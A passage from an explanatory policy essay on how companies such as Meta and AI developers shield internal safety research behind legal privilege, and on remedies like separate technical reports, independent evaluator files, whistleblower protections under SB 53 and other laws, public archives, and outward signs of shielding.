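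The register's bigger weakness is that a manager can informally discourage an idea before anyone has formally proposed it, and more managers may do so once entries have consequences. Only a duty to study a particular question addresses that. The register could also reveal product plans to rivals, and in AI an attacker may learn from a title alone which dangerous ability a model has. A regulator could hold the full entries and publish only the number of studies proposed, completed and stopped until the details were safe to release.

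### Separate legal and technical reports

After an accident or a break-in, a company can run two separate investigations instead of letting lawyers run a single one. Engineers establish what happened and how to prevent it, and their report goes to the people who must fix the product. Lawyers assess the company's legal position and keep their own memo privileged.

The retailer Target set up two such teams after a data breach in 2013. In 2015 a federal judge let it keep most of the lawyers' work secret, partly because the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from other material. The law firm Clark Hill later said it had also used two teams after a cyberattack. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington found little evidence that the firm had run a second investigation, and ordered it to hand over the report it had tried to withhold. Companies therefore have a reason to carry out the technical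 investigation properly, because doing so strengthens their claim to privilege over the legal one.

A law could require the technical report after any serious incident and list what it must contain, such as the timeline, the cause and the recommended repairs. Without that list, a lawyer could still tell the engineers to leave out recommendations. Two teams also cost more than one, and they may get in each other's way during an attack. They may also reach different conclusions, which could help plaintiffs, but a disagreement between two competent teams is useful information for everyone else.

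### Evaluators who keep their own files

An outside evaluator gives the public much less protection if all its evidence stays on the company's computers. A contract or law could let evaluators keep that evidence, including their notes, test results and the transcripts they relied on, for a fixed number of years and give it to a regulator on request. The company could still restrict access among its own staff, but it would no longer control the only copy.

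A company may also seek access to its evaluators' files. The Technical Committee, which helps enforce the court judgment against Google in the search case, receives confidential information from outsiders. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia dealt with a dispute over how much of that information Google could see. Similarly, a Meta employee might hesitate to speak to the auditor if Meta could later read the auditor's notes, so the rules should establish before the first interview whether Meta will have access to them.

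Copies outside the company are easier to steal. For an AI developer, they could include instructions for breaking into software or details of a dangerous biological experiment. An evaluator can encrypt the most dangerous passages and split the key between itself and a regulator, so that neither can open them alone. This arrangement is slower and more expensive than an ordinary file server. The evaluator would also still depend on the company to invite it back, and METR acknowledged that this dependence had affected some of its drafting.

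### What protection do employees have?

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

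These provisions do not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, or an engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents who happens to see the test results. A researcher who finds that a chatbot makes some teenagers more depressed would struggle to use them, because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Another California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities.

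Federal protection depends mainly on who employs the person and what the report is about. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud, including fraud on shareholders, to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Meta researchers could try to rely on this act, but they would have to connect harm to children with what Meta told its investors. A 2016 federal law protects people from liability for giving trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. Senator Grassley, who wrote to Meta about its dismissed researchers, introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI employees more generally.

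None of the laws in force gives an ordinary employee a clear right to hand over privileged documents, and she usually cannot waive the company's privilege. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches lawyer-client confidentiality. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting it about possible violations, but it exempts some agreements about privileged information.

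The employee can still report the underlying facts. She can say that a survey found 40 minutes of lost sleep, where the data are and which slide disappeared. She takes a much greater risk if she forwards the lawyer's email. The crime-fraud exception might apply to it, but a judge would decide that only after she had sent it. It is safer to get advice from her own lawyer, then tell the authorities that the email exists and let them contest the privilege claim. Agencies that receive such material sometimes have separate lawyers screen it before investigators read any of it.

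Legal protection also comes slowly. An employee who loses her job may spend years proving why, and in the meantime her former colleagues may be discouraged from reporting risks themselves. Stronger protection can harm companies, too, since some reports will be mistaken and some will contain information that could help a criminal or a rival. That information is less likely to leak if employees can report to an authority that stores it securely than if their only option is a journalist.

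### Public archives

The tobacco settlements put the companies' documents in public collections, where researchers found patterns that no single lawsuit had examined. States could ask for the same in future settlements. An archive of the research Meta gave to the states would let psychologists check the statistics each side cites against the full surveys. It would also get around the company's limits on access, at least for documents a plaintiff had already obtained.

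Archives become available late, and they lack whatever the company never wrote down or kept privileged. Judges can also keep documents sealed, and a company may pay more for a settlement that keeps them sealed. Florida has limited this since 1990 by barring its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard. Someone would have to pay to remove the names of users and junior employees from millions of pages. AI documents also need to be checked for details that would help someone misuse a model, and some should stay closed for years.

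### Would companies simply study less?

The states used Meta's own research against it, and another company could reasonably conclude from this that its researchers are a legal risk. Every remedy described above makes findings harder to hide, which gives companies another reason not to do the research.

Most companies would probably keep looking for problems that hurt themselves, but a law may also have to penalize them for failing to look for problems that mainly hurt users. In the earlier example, running a $1 million study left the company $3 million worse off overall. If skipping the study brought an expected fine of $4 million, the company would run it.

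The company would then have good reason to run the least revealing study the law allowed. Someone outside the company should therefore write the most important questions and ask them in the same words every year. Meta's 2021 survey of users aged 13 to 15 would be a reasonable model. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that find a danger, disclose it and fix it promptly, although the audit studies show that too large a reduction can make some companies more careless.

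### Signs that outsiders could watch for

Outsiders can look for shielding before anyone files a lawsuit, but each of the signs has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A company stops a regular series of safety publications | The team moved the figures to another report | Whether the same figures still appear anywhere |
| Lawyers approve study topics | The study involves children, or a lawsuit is pending | Whether lawyers review how researchers handle data or also which questions they ask |
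| Research stops after a bad first result | The first study had a serious flaw | Whether a better study follows |
| Reports replace numbers with general descriptions | The old measure was unreliable | Whether the company explains the change and publishes a new measure |
| Several researchers leave and complain about limits on publication | They had better offers, or their work was weak | Whether they describe the same limits independently |
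| The company deletes data from sensitive studies sooner than other data | Privacy law requires it | Whether anonymous results survive |
| An evaluator's report has large cuts | The missing text would help attackers or rivals | Whether the evaluator confirms that its conclusions are unaffected |

One sign should change an outsider's opinion only a little. Suppose a quarter of companies shield their research, and a sign appears at 60 per cent of those companies and 30 per cent of the others. An outsider who sees it should raise their estimate of the chance of shielding from 25 to 40 per cent. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength would raise it to 57 per cent. But signs are often related, since one cautious new head of the legal department could cause several of them. A related second sign adds much less.

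The signs are also easiest to see at companies that used to be open. Outsiders can notice when a company stops publishing safety studies, but a company that has never published one gives them no such sign, and it may have no researchers to resign in protest.
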